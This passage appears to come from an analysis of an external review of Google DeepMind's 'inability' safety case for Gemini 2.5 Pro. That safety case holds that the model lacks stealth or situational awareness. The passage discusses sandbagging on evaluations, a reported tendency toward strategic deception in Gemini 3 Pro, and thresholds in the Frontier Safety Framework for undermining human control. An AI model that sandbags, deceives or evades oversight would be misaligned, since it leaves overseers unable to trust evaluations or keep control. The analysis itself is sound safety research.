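The reviewers give several reasons why the same doubts may apply to both capabilities. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, while a deployed system also has tools, memory and instructions that could increase both capabilities. Better supporting software could raise the scores on both sets of challenges.

A model might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers have no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, but they object that the safety case gives no argument against it. Sandbagging is a particular problem for this "or" because the tests are least reliable in the case that line 2 has to exclude. Line 2 is false only if the model has both stealth and situational awareness, and such a model would be the best able to recognise a test and hide what it can do.

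There is also less evidence than the number of challenges suggests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness challenges test whether a model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so they count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth challenges, they think two meaningfully support the claim that the model lacks the capability and two are weak evidence against it. For both capabilities, they conclude that the results moderately support the claim that the model does poorly on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack the capability in deployment.

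One of the reviewers' counter-cases also contains an "or". It makes six objections to the tests, any of which is supposed to be enough if it is strong. But three of them each concern only one capability: the awareness challenges are too narrow, they measure actions instead of awareness, and the stealth evidence is thinner than it looks. If one of these objections succeeds, the other branch remains, and under Google DeepMind's "or" one branch is enough. Each would suffice only against a claim that the model lacks both capabilities, which the counter-case attacks but line 2 does not assert. The other three objections apply to both branches: possible sandbagging, the limits of testing a model from the outside, and the lack of any argument that such tests are sufficient.

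### Google's position

Google DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began. The reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft but do not report a reply about the "or". Phuong and colleagues had already listed many of the same doubts, including sandbagging, noisy human baselines and the possibility that companies will oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. They still expected the case to hold in the near future.

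The inability claim has affected Google's judgement of a later model. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. At the time, Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory and had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

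Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, made the approach a regular part of the company's risk management. It defines a capability level at which a model has enough situational awareness "and" stealth that Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk and, if necessary, add safeguards to internal use.

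By De Morgan's law, a model stays below the level if it lacks either capability. Stealth here means getting around basic oversight, which sounds less demanding than top human-level stealth and may partly answer the objection about thresholds. But a model with excellent stealth and too little situational awareness would still not trigger the periodic assessments unless it reached another of the framework's levels.
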